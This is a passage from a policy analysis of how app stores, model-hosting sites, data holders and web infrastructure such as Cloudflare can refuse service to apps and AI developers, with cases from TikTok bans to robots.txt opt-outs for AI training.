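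Users can get around the rule in two ways. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) describes an "advanced flow" for installing apps from unverified developers, which requires the user to restart the phone and wait 24 hours. Users can also install an app from a computer with a programmers' tool called adb. The delay has a legitimate purpose, since a phone scammer cannot easily keep a victim waiting for a day. Google (2026) presents the arrangement as preserving users' freedom to install apps from any source.

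Few developers will notice the change, since Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* reports that more than 99% of apps on the Play Store already had a registration by June 2026. The change matters for an app that Google or a government wants gone. If Google refuses to verify the developer, people can still install the app by restarting their phone and waiting a day, but vDOS's experience with Bitcoin suggests that most won't do so. Android is still more open than the iPhone, but the gap is narrowing as competition law loosens Apple's control and Google tightens its own.

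### TikTok and the VPN apps

Governments noticed early that app stores could control access to software. In 2017 China began requiring a licence for virtual private networks, or VPNs, which encrypt a user's traffic and can bypass the state's blocks. Apple removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store that year. iPhone owners could still download one by opening an Apple account in another country, but that took some knowledge and often a foreign payment method. Android users in China faced different obstacles, because Google's store does not operate there and local phone makers run their own.

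India first tried banning TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in April 2019. After an order from the Madras High Court, Apple and Google removed it from their Indian stores for about two weeks. People who already had the app kept using it, so the removal hurt ByteDance, TikTok's owner, mostly by keeping out new users. ByteDance put its losses at up to $500,000 a day.

The second ban, in June 2020, went much further. After a deadly border clash between Chinese and Indian soldiers, the government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. The app stores removed them, internet providers blocked their traffic, and TikTok stopped serving its roughly 200 million Indian users. Indians kept watching short videos on other services. Instagram launched its imitation, Reels, in India nine days later, and YouTube tested its own there in September. The government had objected to TikTok's Chinese ownership,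 so this shift did not make the ban a failure.

A US law passed in April 2024 gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business, and set penalties for the app's suppliers, not its users, if the deadline was missed. After that date, any app store that distributed or updated TikTok, and any company that hosted it, faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user it served. With 170 million users, the maximum was $850 billion.

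The threat led to compliance by the deadline. On the evening of 18 January, TikTok stopped working in the United States, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. Many users had already moved to RedNote, another Chinese app, which reached the top of Apple's download chart. For a few days, the law pushed Americans toward the kind of company it was meant to keep them away from.

President-elect Donald Trump then promised not to enforce the law. TikTok's hosts accepted the promise, and the service was running again the next day. Apple and Google were more cautious, since a later administration might still have sued them. They restored the app to their stores on 13 February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. Until then, TikTok offered Android users a copy from its own website, but it could not do the same for iPhone users.

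Trump kept postponing enforcement for a year. In January 2026, ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. Apple and Google could have removed TikTok from their app stores at any time that year, which would have immediately cut off new users and updates, but they no longer had a legal reason to. The threat of a ban probably helped bring about the sale, though a year late and on terms the president negotiated.

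### Sites that host AI models

Sites that host AI models are more like web hosts than app stores, because a model is a file that anyone can copy and run. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) examined how the model hosts Hugging Face, Civitai, and GitHub (the main site for sharing software) decide what to remove.

Hugging Face had little or no content policy when its first serious case arrived in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, had trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's notoriously hateful politics board and uploaded it as "GPT-4chan". The company's chief executive at first wanted to keep it available with warnings and without the one-click demonstration. Staff looked for a way to restrict it to researchers, could not find one they trusted, and blocked access completely. But the model he had started from and the collection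 of posts were already public, so anyone with enough computing power and some skill could have recreated GPT-4chan.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, because one of its components had a licence that forbade political use. The company said the rights holder had made the request, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were involved. GitHub had received a similar demand from China in 2021 and apparently declined to remove the software worldwide.

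Model-hosting sites often prefer to make a model harder to get rather than remove it. They can switch off the demonstration page, require an account, or ask for contact details before a download. Gorwa and Veale doubt that asking for contact details does much, since nobody checks them, and suggest that it may be "friction theatre". Removed software can also reappear. In 2019 DeepNude's creator withdrew the program, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, after a public outcry. Others rebuilt it and posted copies on GitHub. GitHub deleted those, but several imitations were still available there in late 2023. In 2024 Civitai began selling a "Vault" in which users could keep models that the site later deleted.

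The best numbers on removed models come from Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They searched eight sites for image models that advertise a prohibited use and found 23,947. Their definition of "harmful" is broad, covering any model whose use is prohibited or restricted by at least one of seven sites. About 76% of the models make sexual images and 38% copy protected characters, with some overlap, and much of this is legal in many countries. The count also includes 935 models that imitate real people and 1,105 that put minors in sexual contexts.

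Wang and colleagues report that 41% of the models are copies from another site. Nearly all of these copies are on Civarchive, a catalogue of Civitai's models where every entry counts as a copy. On the other seven sites, the share is about 9%. Of Civarchive's 8,318 entries, 997 were models that Civitai had deleted but people could still download. The survival rate of deleted models can't be calculated from this count, because a deleted model that left no copy would not have appeared in the search.

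Archivists can copy models to another site very quickly. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day someone added a large number of its models to Civarchive, enough to make that month the busiest in the dataset. About 95% of the models in the study are "LoRA" files, small additions that adjust a larger model, so an archivist can copy thousands of them easily.

Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files behind Civarchive's links to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Because the files are so concentrated, Hugging Face could delete the collections quickly if it knew about them, but it depends heavily on users to report bad material, and four-fifths of the collections had an empty description or none. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), some of the models of real people that users had moved from Civitai to Hugging Face stayed up for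 nearly five months, despite several requests to remove them.

Gorwa and Veale expected campaigners to press the payment firms, advertisers and hosts of the worst model-sharing sites, as they had with Kiwi Farms. Payment firms did act against Civitai in 2025. But a downloaded model, unlike a forum post, works just as well without the site it came from.

### Fake nudes in the app stores

Most people who want a fake nude of a classmate will look for an app rather than install an image model on a home computer. Apple and Google have the control over apps in their stores that Hugging Face lacks over image models. Both companies prohibit "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a person into a fake nude. In January 2026, the *TTP Report* from Campaign for Accountability's research arm, the Tech Transparency Project, found 55 such apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's.

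Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that people had downloaded the apps more than 700 million times and spent over $117 million on them, and that Apple listed some as suitable for children aged four or nine. The download figure includes people who used general face-swapping or video apps for harmless purposes, and nobody outside the companies knows what share made nudes.

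The stores take a commission of up to 30%, or at most about $35 million of that revenue. This is a trivial sum for Apple and Google, so careless checking is a better explanation than greed. A developer can describe an app as a photo editor when applying for approval, and a reviewer who doesn't test whether it can undress people in photos will miss that feature.

Many of the apps disappeared after the report, as Android Authority noted, though several stayed. The Tech Transparency Project investigated again in April 2026. Tech Newsday's *Apple, Google search tools flagged for surfacing “nudify” deepfake apps* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of the top results for searches such as "nudify" and "undress" could make altered images of women. The stores had also sold advertisements for some of these apps, and Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026) found that their search boxes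 suggested other terms that led to more such apps. A company that can sell advertisements on searches for "deepfake" can also block those searches. In May, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organisations that asked state attorneys general to take Apple and Google to court.

The dispute over Grok tested the app stores against a much larger target. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In early January 2026, X users were using Grok to produce large numbers of sexual images of real women and children. On 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X fixed the problem. In the version of their letter that Wyden's office published, they said that ignoring X's conduct would make a mockery of the stores' rules.

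By then X had restricted the image tool to paying users, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). NBC News' *Senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok* reported that Grok was fourth on Apple's chart that morning and tenth on Google's, and that neither company had answered its questions. Google's rules forbid apps that distribute nonconsensual sexual content, and both stores had removed small nudify apps for doing what Grok was doing.

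App stores have defensible reasons to treat X differently. Removing it would have punished the hundreds of millions of people who use it for other things, and Grok would still have been available in any browser. But when a store enforces a rule against an unknown developer and not against Elon Musk, that developer's customers have an obvious alternative in Musk's product.

### Why some refusals last

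Apple had more power over TikTok than Cloudflare had over Kiwi Farms, mostly because Apple controls the device. Cloudflare could withdraw only its own service, and visitors' browsers would still open the forum if it reappeared elsewhere. Apple could keep TikTok's app off iPhones no matter who hosted it. That power does not extend to websites, so it is greatest over things a browser cannot do, such as running a VPN.

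Where nobody controls the device, the number of substitutes matters more. Suppliers with few substitutes can do the most damage by refusing service, but they often have the most reason to fear doing so. Kiwi Farms' dark web address used a certificate from Harica, a Greek organisation that is one of only two issuing certificates of that kind. In May 2023 Harica announced that it would revoke the certificate, giving the forum three days to find another supplier. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out how few alternatives the forum had. Cloudflare had worried about setting a precedent for similar reasons.

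Sustained enforcement is easier for an app store than for a Twitter campaign, because a store can check every new app before anyone downloads it. The nudify apps show that a store may not make the effort. Outsiders found some of these apps in January and more in April, using search terms that store employees could have tried at any time.

Like Hugging Face, a data holder that sells copies has no control over a file once someone has downloaded it. Ukraine's arrangement for its drone videos is closer to Apple's, because the ministry keeps the files and can later refuse uses it previously allowed.

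## Which data holders AI developers depend on

No data holder has the power over AI models that Apple has over iPhone apps. Developers collect data from many places, and the holders they need for pre-training mostly differ from those they need for fine-tuning or retrieval.

### What each kind of holder supplies

Web archives supply text for pre-training. The main one is Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that has saved web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them for free. Common Crawl says that its archive holds more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), that about 18 people run it, and that it adds a new crawl of over two billion pages roughly every month. More than 80% of the text that OpenAI assembled for GPT-3 came from the archive. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023, found that developers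 had trained at least 64% of them on filtered versions of it. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the archive held only a very small part of the web.

Large platforms supply what their users write and upload. Reddit has conversations and opinions about products, YouTube has video and speech, and GitHub has code. Developers use all of these in pre-training, and Reddit's newest posts are also useful for retrieval. Google owns YouTube and Microsoft owns GitHub, and both companies compete with the developers who want the platforms' data.

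Publishers supply news, books and journals. Their archives are useful for pre-training, while current articles matter for retrieval because a model's training doesn't cover events that happen after it ends.

Vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor supply fine-tuning material, including worked answers, ratings of a model's answers, and training environments. They make much of this material to order, so they usually know who the customer is before the data exists.

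Scientific databases supply AI developers with measurements. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of those shapes. Ordinary web text could not have replaced this data.

Hospitals, banks and factories hold private records that crawlers cannot reach, and developers want these for fine-tuning and retrieval in particular fields. guywj adds that any organisation using an AI agent produces a record of where the agent failed and where staff had to correct it. AI companies need such records to improve their next models.

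### Why data is hard to withhold

A developer may still have a publisher's articles after the publisher ends the licence, whereas a merchant loses its account when the bank closes it.

Data is non-rival, meaning any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Copying it also costs almost nothing, so a holder that sells its files to ten customers has created ten other possible suppliers. Data is also easy to hide. As *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* points out, computing power for AI requires data centres and specialised hardware, but a dataset can be carried on a few hard drives. A developer can sometimes use its own model to make synthetic data, which no outside supplier can withhold.

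*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares data with computing power on four properties that make an input to AI easier to control.

| Property | What it lets a regulator do | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Notice that someone is using it | High | Low |
| Excludability | Stop someone from using it | High | Medium |
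| Quantifiability | Measure how much someone has | High | Medium |
| Supply concentration | Deal with only a few suppliers | High | Low |

The chip industry is highly concentrated. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. Whoever has a chip can immediately end everyone else's use of it by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply.

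These ratings are judgements, and each covers every kind of data at once. The supply of English prose is not concentrated, but a national health service may be the only source of its patients' records. Sastry and colleagues explain that a holder can keep data private until publishing it but has little control afterwards. The "medium" rating for excludability therefore fits few datasets, since hospital files are closer to high and web pages closer to low.

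### Stocks and flows

A data holder's power after a sale depends partly on how quickly its data goes out of date. guywj distinguishes a stock, which is a fixed collection such as an archive of satellite images, from a flow, which people or machines keep adding to. A buyer that has copied a stock has no reason to come back, while one that wants a flow has to return or make do with old data.

Publishers have found it hard to get their articles removed from an archive once they have been collected. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Digital Content Next, the American publishers' trade body, demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and delete what it already had. Common Crawl had earlier agreed to remove articles from the New York Times and from Danish publishers, but *The Atlantic* reported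 in November 2025 that the articles were still there. Common Crawl had told some publishers that the removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Yet *The Atlantic*'s reporter found no content file that appeared to have changed since 2016, according to PPC Land.

Common Crawl replied that it had acted in good faith, and that a small team could not quickly delete material from an archive of many petabytes. This defence has some merit, because the archive's files cannot be edited once they are written, so removing an article presumably means replacing the file that contains it. But even a complete deletion would leave the filtered copies made by other organisations, such as Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb. Developers of language models rely on these filtered versions, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025).

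A flow of new data gives nobody much power if too many people control it. Factory sensors constantly produce new readings, but thousands of firms own the sensors, so no institution can set terms for all of them. The Protein Data Bank is a single collection that scientists keep adding to, but they do so because it is open to everyone. guywj doubts that a government could persuade them to contribute to a closed version.

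Britain's National Health Service seems to have what the others lack, which is legal custody of its records and a daily supply of new ones from patients. The records are not yet in one place, and guywj leaves open whether centralising them is politically possible. However, a developer might learn so much from a single training run on the records that it could do without updates for years. In response, guywj proposes confining training to the NHS's own computers and having AI systems query the live records. This would preserve the NHS's control over uses that need current information about patients, but not over uses such as recognising tumours, which a model can keep doing after learning from old scans.

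### What a developer loses when a holder refuses

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how websites' refusals of AI crawlers affect model performance. They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages derived from Common Crawl, and removed every page from sites that, in January 2025, disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt, a file stating what crawlers may fetch. This removed 8% of the text. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on the reduced one, then gave both ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The first model averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. A third model, whose training data also excluded pages from 1,158 news publishers, performed about the same.

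News was easy to replace because other sites had repeated it. Documents sharing a 50-word passage with the New York Times website were still three-quarters as common in the reduced collection as in the full one. Medical publishers were harder to replace, and restoring their pages late in training noticeably improved the model's factual knowledge. Models trained only on permitted pages were also worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements designed to fool them.

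The result for general knowledge is weaker than it looks because the models were tiny by current standards and failed so many questions that the tests had little chance of detecting lost knowledge. On one test with five possible answers per question, all three models scored about 20%, the same as guessing. A larger model might have shown a larger difference. The finding about republished news does not have this problem, because it comes from counting matching passages in the text itself.

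The table below applies the test of replacement cost to six data holders or kinds of holder. The times are rough estimates.

| Holder | Suppliers | Substitutes | Time to replace | Do copies circulate? | Can the holder detect use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | One large free archive | Filtered copies; the developer's own crawler | Days for old pages, months for a new crawl | Yes, many | Rarely |
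| Reddit | One | Other forums; review sites | Days for old posts; new ones have no full substitute | Yes, of old posts | It can see visits but not training |
| News publishers | Thousands | Other outlets with the same facts | Days | Yes | When a model repeats an article |
| Vendors of training tasks | Dozens | Other vendors; the developer's staff; synthetic tasks | Weeks to months | Few | It knows the buyer but not later uses |
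| Protein Data Bank | One | None of similar quality | Hours to download a copy, decades to rebuild | Yes, complete ones | No |
| National health records | One per country | Other countries' records; insurers | Years | Few | Yes, if training happens on its own computers |

The Protein Data Bank would be the hardest of these to rebuild, but it has almost no power to refuse anyone access because anyone can already get a complete copy. Health services are a more plausible chokepoint, though only for medical AI. Their refusal to share data would hardly affect a company that makes a coding assistant.

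Vendors have less leverage than the scarcity of their data and frontier developers' demand for it suggest, because much of what they sell is the time of experts, whom a developer can also hire. If the 256 professionals behind Mercor's evaluation suite each earned $1,000 a day, an invented figure, their five to ten days of work would have cost $1.3 million to $2.6 million in total. Recruiting the experts and building the software would add to that, but a large AI company could do both within months. Changing vendors is quicker. When Meta bought almost half of Scale AI in June 2025, Google, Scale's largest customer, began talking to Scale's competitors within days.

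A developer would suffer more if every American vendor refused at once, just as the software counterfeiters suffered most when no bank would take them. Even then, the developer could hire experts in other countries.

### Reddit's licence with Google

Reddit sells Google access to its posts for about $60 million a year, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*. In July 2026, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew the licence because Google's AI answers were taking away its visitors. Someone who reads a summary of a Reddit discussion on Google's results page may never open Reddit or see its advertisements.

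Google's licence is a small part of Reddit's business. Reddit's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (ykevinzhang, 2026, *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*), of which $847 million came from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). All of Reddit's data licences together therefore brought in at most the remaining $48 million. Google's share would be about $15 million, or 1.7% of total revenue.

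At the third quarter's rate, Reddit earns about $3.4 billion a year from advertising. It loses money on the licence if supplying Google costs it more than 1.8% of that. Reddit has warned that its daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. If they fell by 10% and advertising revenue fell by the same proportion, Reddit would lose about $340 million a year. Refusing to supply Google would then pay for itself if it prevented a little under a fifth of that loss.

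This calculation probably overstates the appeal of refusing. People who arrive from a search often read one page and leave, so they are likely to be worth less to advertisers than regular members. Google could also keep answering questions using content from other sites, and Reddit might lose ordinary search visitors. Even so, the licence earns Reddit little enough that it could afford to give it up.

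It is harder to tell whether Google would suffer. The price is trivial for a company of its size, and many of the older posts are available elsewhere. Newer posts matter more, because someone choosing between this year's phones has no use for opinions from 2019. Reddit is moving to limit its posts to logged-in users, which would give it more control over access to new posts but make the site harder for new readers to find.

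The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that Reddit's existing deals with Google and OpenAI were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but that it had no new ones to announce in July. Its shares fell 21% the next day. The lack of new deals may mean that AI companies can do without Reddit, as they might otherwise be expected to compete for licences. Reddit may instead have been holding out for better terms, since its executives also want chatbots to credit Reddit and send users to it. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, called data licensing "an expanding marketplace".

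News publishers are in a weaker position, partly because the law is unsettled. In November 2026, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling in the case against OpenAI on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without consent (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A victory for OpenAI would not force publishers to open their sites, but it would give developers less reason to pay for articles they can already get. Developers may also be able to get articles from third parties. The New York Times and three other newspapers have sued Brave, a browser and search company, accusing it of selling scraped articles to AI firms (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*).

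### Whether data is running out

A developer's substitutes would matter less if all good data were becoming scarce, as Hausenloy and colleagues expected in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They argued that developers need more data as they use more computing power, and cited estimates that public text suitable for training could run out between 2026 and 2032. In their view, the shortage would create "natural control points", where a government could prevent models from growing faster than society could manage.

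Their paper overstates how fast the need for data grows. It describes the need as rising roughly in proportion to computing power, but the DeepMind study it cites found that developers should increase a model's size and its training data at the same rate. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together:

computation ∝ parameters × data

If a model's size and its training text both grow tenfold, the computation needed to train it grows a hundredfold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is 300 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and says that leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion. Developers could therefore use 20 times as much text, and 400 times as much computation if model size grew in proportion. But Caputo notes that companies were apparently having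 trouble long before that limit, perhaps because much of the remaining text is poor or hard to get.

Caputo thought data was unlikely to be the main obstacle to AI progress, especially if synthetic data worked well. But a particular risky capability might still depend on a specialised source, such as some biological data. A government could then require developers to report using such data, or an institution could hold it and give access only to vetted researchers.

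For general text, Caputo's view has held up better. The predicted period of shortage began in 2026, and models have kept improving, partly because developers turned to reinforcement learning, the trial and error that agents go through in training environments. A thousand marked attempts at one maths problem give the developer a thousand new examples without an outside supplier. Marking also reduces the known risk that models can deteriorate when trained repeatedly on unfiltered synthetic data from other models.

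The main cost of producing these examples is computing power. A government that wanted to slow this kind of training would have more success with chips than with publishers. Caputo also points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within a few months. That would have been difficult if o1 had depended on a dataset that only OpenAI could get. (OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on the output of its models, in which case OpenAI was itself a data holder whose refusal had failed.)

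Training by trial and error still needs people. A program can check a proof or run code, but a lawyer has to decide what makes a contract good, and in laboratory biology the only reliable check may be an experiment. Dagher describes vendors relying on experienced professionals, which suggests that expert judgement is now scarcer than text. Hausenloy and colleagues may therefore prove right about scarcity in narrower fields. If every vendor refused to supply a developer today, the developer's models would probably fall behind first in work such as law and medicine, where no program can reliably grade the answers.

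## How websites refuse AI crawlers

Websites usually refuse AI developers by turning away their crawlers, without negotiating. Cloudflare, the content delivery network that dropped Kiwi Farms, announced in September 2025 that more than 3.8 million domains were using its service to say they did not want AI companies to train on their content (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare can also block a crawler outright, and in 2026 it threatened to block Google's.

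### What happens when a crawler asks for a page

A well-behaved crawler begins by fetching robots.txt, a text file at the site's main address. The file contains groups of rules, and each group names one or more crawlers and lists what they may fetch. A newspaper that wants readers from Google but does not want OpenAI or Common Crawl to collect its articles could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
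Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler, CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler, and the slash stands for the whole site. The file is only a request, and a crawler obeys it only if its operator has programmed it to.

Crawlers from large AI companies check robots.txt often, even though these checks are a small share of their requests. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 per property per day. The robots.txt standard advises crawlers to refresh their copy of the file every 24 hours, so these crawlers were reading it often enough. The figures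 don't show whether they obeyed it.

The site then has to work out who sent each request. Every request includes a name, called the user agent, but the sender supplies it, so a scraper can claim to be Googlebot or an ordinary browser. Large operators publish the internet addresses their crawlers use, so a site can check whether a request in Google's name came from Google. Without this check, a site may blame the wrong company. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research that found only moderate compliance with robots.txt among AI crawlers and attributed some violations to impostors.

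Once a site can identify a crawler, it can block it at the network's edge, where the site's content delivery network returns an error instead of the page. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, one such network, according to the company's Jin-Hee Lee and Bryan Becker (*Your site, your rules*). Cloudflare gives "Verified" status to operators that identify their crawlers honestly and do not abuse their access, and by default it blocks bots without that status. A crawler that successfully disguises itself as a human visitor can still get through.

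Once a crawler has fetched a page, the site has no technical control over whether the operator lists the copy in a search index, trains a model on it, or does both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta run crawlers that only collect training data, so a site can block those without losing search visitors. Google, Apple and Microsoft run mixed-use crawlers, which gather pages for both a search index and AI training. A site that wants to refuse only the training has to rely on the operator's promise. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* describes Google-Extended as a control over the use of a site's content in training. Google-Extended is a name that sites can use in robots.txt and has no crawler of its own. If a site disallows it, Googlebot still fetches the page, but Google promises not to train its Gemini models on that page.

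### Cloudflare's threat to block Googlebot

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare announced a plan that would have made such promises unnecessary. From 15 September, it would treat a crawler with several uses according to the strictest rule for any of them. If a customer refused training, Cloudflare would block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, even if the customer wanted to appear in search results. Lee and Becker wanted operators to run separate crawlers for search, training and AI agents. They argued that small sites otherwise faced a "Faustian bargain" between accepting training and becoming hard to find.

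Under the plan, Cloudflare would also block training crawlers and AI agents by default from any page with advertising, reasoning that an advertisement shows the owner wants people to visit. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this default would apply to new sites and to every free customer who had not changed the settings.

The threat was weak because much of the harm would have fallen on Cloudflare's own customers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that about 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while under 1% block search crawlers. If Cloudflare serves a fifth of the web's domains, the plan would have closed roughly 3 or 4% of the web's domains to Googlebot. Google could have tolerated that for some time, but a site that disappeared from Google's results might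 lose a large share of its readers within weeks. Many site owners would probably have stopped blocking AI training before Google gave in.

Cloudflare began to soften the plan on 21 August, when it announced a tool called Bot Preference Sync. The tool writes a site's robots.txt to match the settings its owner has chosen in Cloudflare's control panel. Lee, in *Say it once*, explained that some crawlers treat a mismatch between the file and the actual blocks as a reason to disregard the file or try to get around the blocks. The same post dropped the advertising default for most new customers. It also introduced an option that let mixed-use crawlers keep visiting sites that refuse training, if their operators met four conditions:

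- They obey a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
- They let sites opt out of AI summaries.
- They report which pages they made available for training, along with figures on search results.
- They show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

The third condition would give sites some information about what happens after a fetch. Cloudflare also publishes a record of which leading AI companies' crawlers meet the conditions.

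Cloudflare finished backing away from the July plan on 15 September, the day it was due to begin. It now labels the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft "Accountable" and offers four settings for training.

| Setting | Training-only crawlers | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Can fetch pages | Can fetch pages |
| Disallow AI Training | Cannot fetch pages | Can fetch pages for search, with a request in robots.txt not to train on them |
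| Block on pages with ads | Cannot fetch those pages | Cannot fetch those pages, even for search |
| Block | Cannot fetch any page | Cannot fetch any page, even for search |

Cloudflare moved sites that already blocked training to the Disallow setting, so they stayed in search results. An owner can still block Googlebot, but refusing training no longer blocks it as a side effect.

Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the outcome as a model shared with Microsoft, Google and Apple. Cloudflare did obtain a concession from Microsoft, which now aims to honour the robots.txt rule from early 2027. However, Microsoft received the "Accountable" label, which is supposed to be a reward for honouring that rule, months before it plans to do so. Google and Apple gave up much less because they already honoured training opt-outs (Southern, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking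 Googlebot*, 2026).

Oddly, the companies that did what Cloudflare wanted also face stricter controls than Google. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate training crawlers, which Cloudflare blocks at the edge of its network when a site refuses training. Google uses the same crawler for search and training, so it receives the page along with a request not to train on it. A site cannot check whether Google honours that request, and even the page-level reports that Cloudflare asked for would be Google's own account. A canary token (a unique string planted in the page) would expose a violation only if a model later reproduced the string.

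### One refusal for several companies

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single robots.txt rule that refuses training by all participating companies. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had written the draft standard and submitted it that day to the internet standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A site writes an ordinary group of rules, but puts `__usage_ai-training` where a crawler's name would go. The draft uses a made-up name because Google's software discards any kind of line it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

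According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft will start supporting the opt-out on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027. Anthropic had begun building support but gave no date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months". Meta has not committed to the opt-out.

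Microsoft will also let sites refuse "grounding", its word for retrieving pages to answer a question, and still appear in Bing's ordinary results (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). Google's new rule covers both training and the retrieval of pages for Gemini's answers, so a site can't refuse only one of them.

A site's existing rules do not count as the shared refusal, even if they disallow every crawler. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards group, objected that the draft treats silence as permission. Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, called the new rule "window dressing" because the four companies had not promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying pages from other firms' scrapers. Bannister's objection is more serious, because a publisher can state its refusal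 by adding two lines to a file, but those lines do not affect copies that other organisations hold.

### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), the usual baseline, audited 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. It found that in the year from 2023 to 2024, sites used robots.txt to close off about 5% of the text in C4, Google's filtered copy of Common Crawl, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text in C4, so many sites' terms forbade crawling that their robots.txt allowed.

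Later counts show that refusal depends heavily on the kind of site. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* measured the most visited sites in August and September 2025, and HasData, a web-scraping company, published a count in 2026.

| Sites | Refuse GPTBot | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top million | 10.6% | *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* |
| Top 100,000 | 13.4% | *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* |
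| Top thousand | 25.2% | *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* |
| Top 10,000 | 7.9% | HasData |
| News publishers | 50.5% | HasData |

HasData's figure for the top 10,000 sites looks too low beside the others. The two counts may define a block differently, so the table does not show that refusals fell in 2026. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites a study that found that refusals surged early and then rose more gradually, while a small but growing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers.

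Sites are more willing to let an AI company fetch a page to answer a question than to train a model. In 2025, 6.5% of the top million sites blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a user's request. Unlike training crawls, these fetches may bring readers back to the site.

*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) argues that the quality of the remaining open web declines because the best publishers close their sites first. For general knowledge, though, the experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that developers have lost little so far.

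### What refusal costs a publisher

A bank that drops a spammer loses one bad customer. A publisher that refuses a crawler might lose readers, if chatbots stop mentioning it. Zhao and Berman tried to measure this loss using 30 large news sites, 24 of which began blocking AI crawlers at various dates, mostly in 2023. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared each site's traffic before and after it blocked with traffic at sites that had not blocked by then:

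effect of blocking = change at sites that blocked − change at sites that had not

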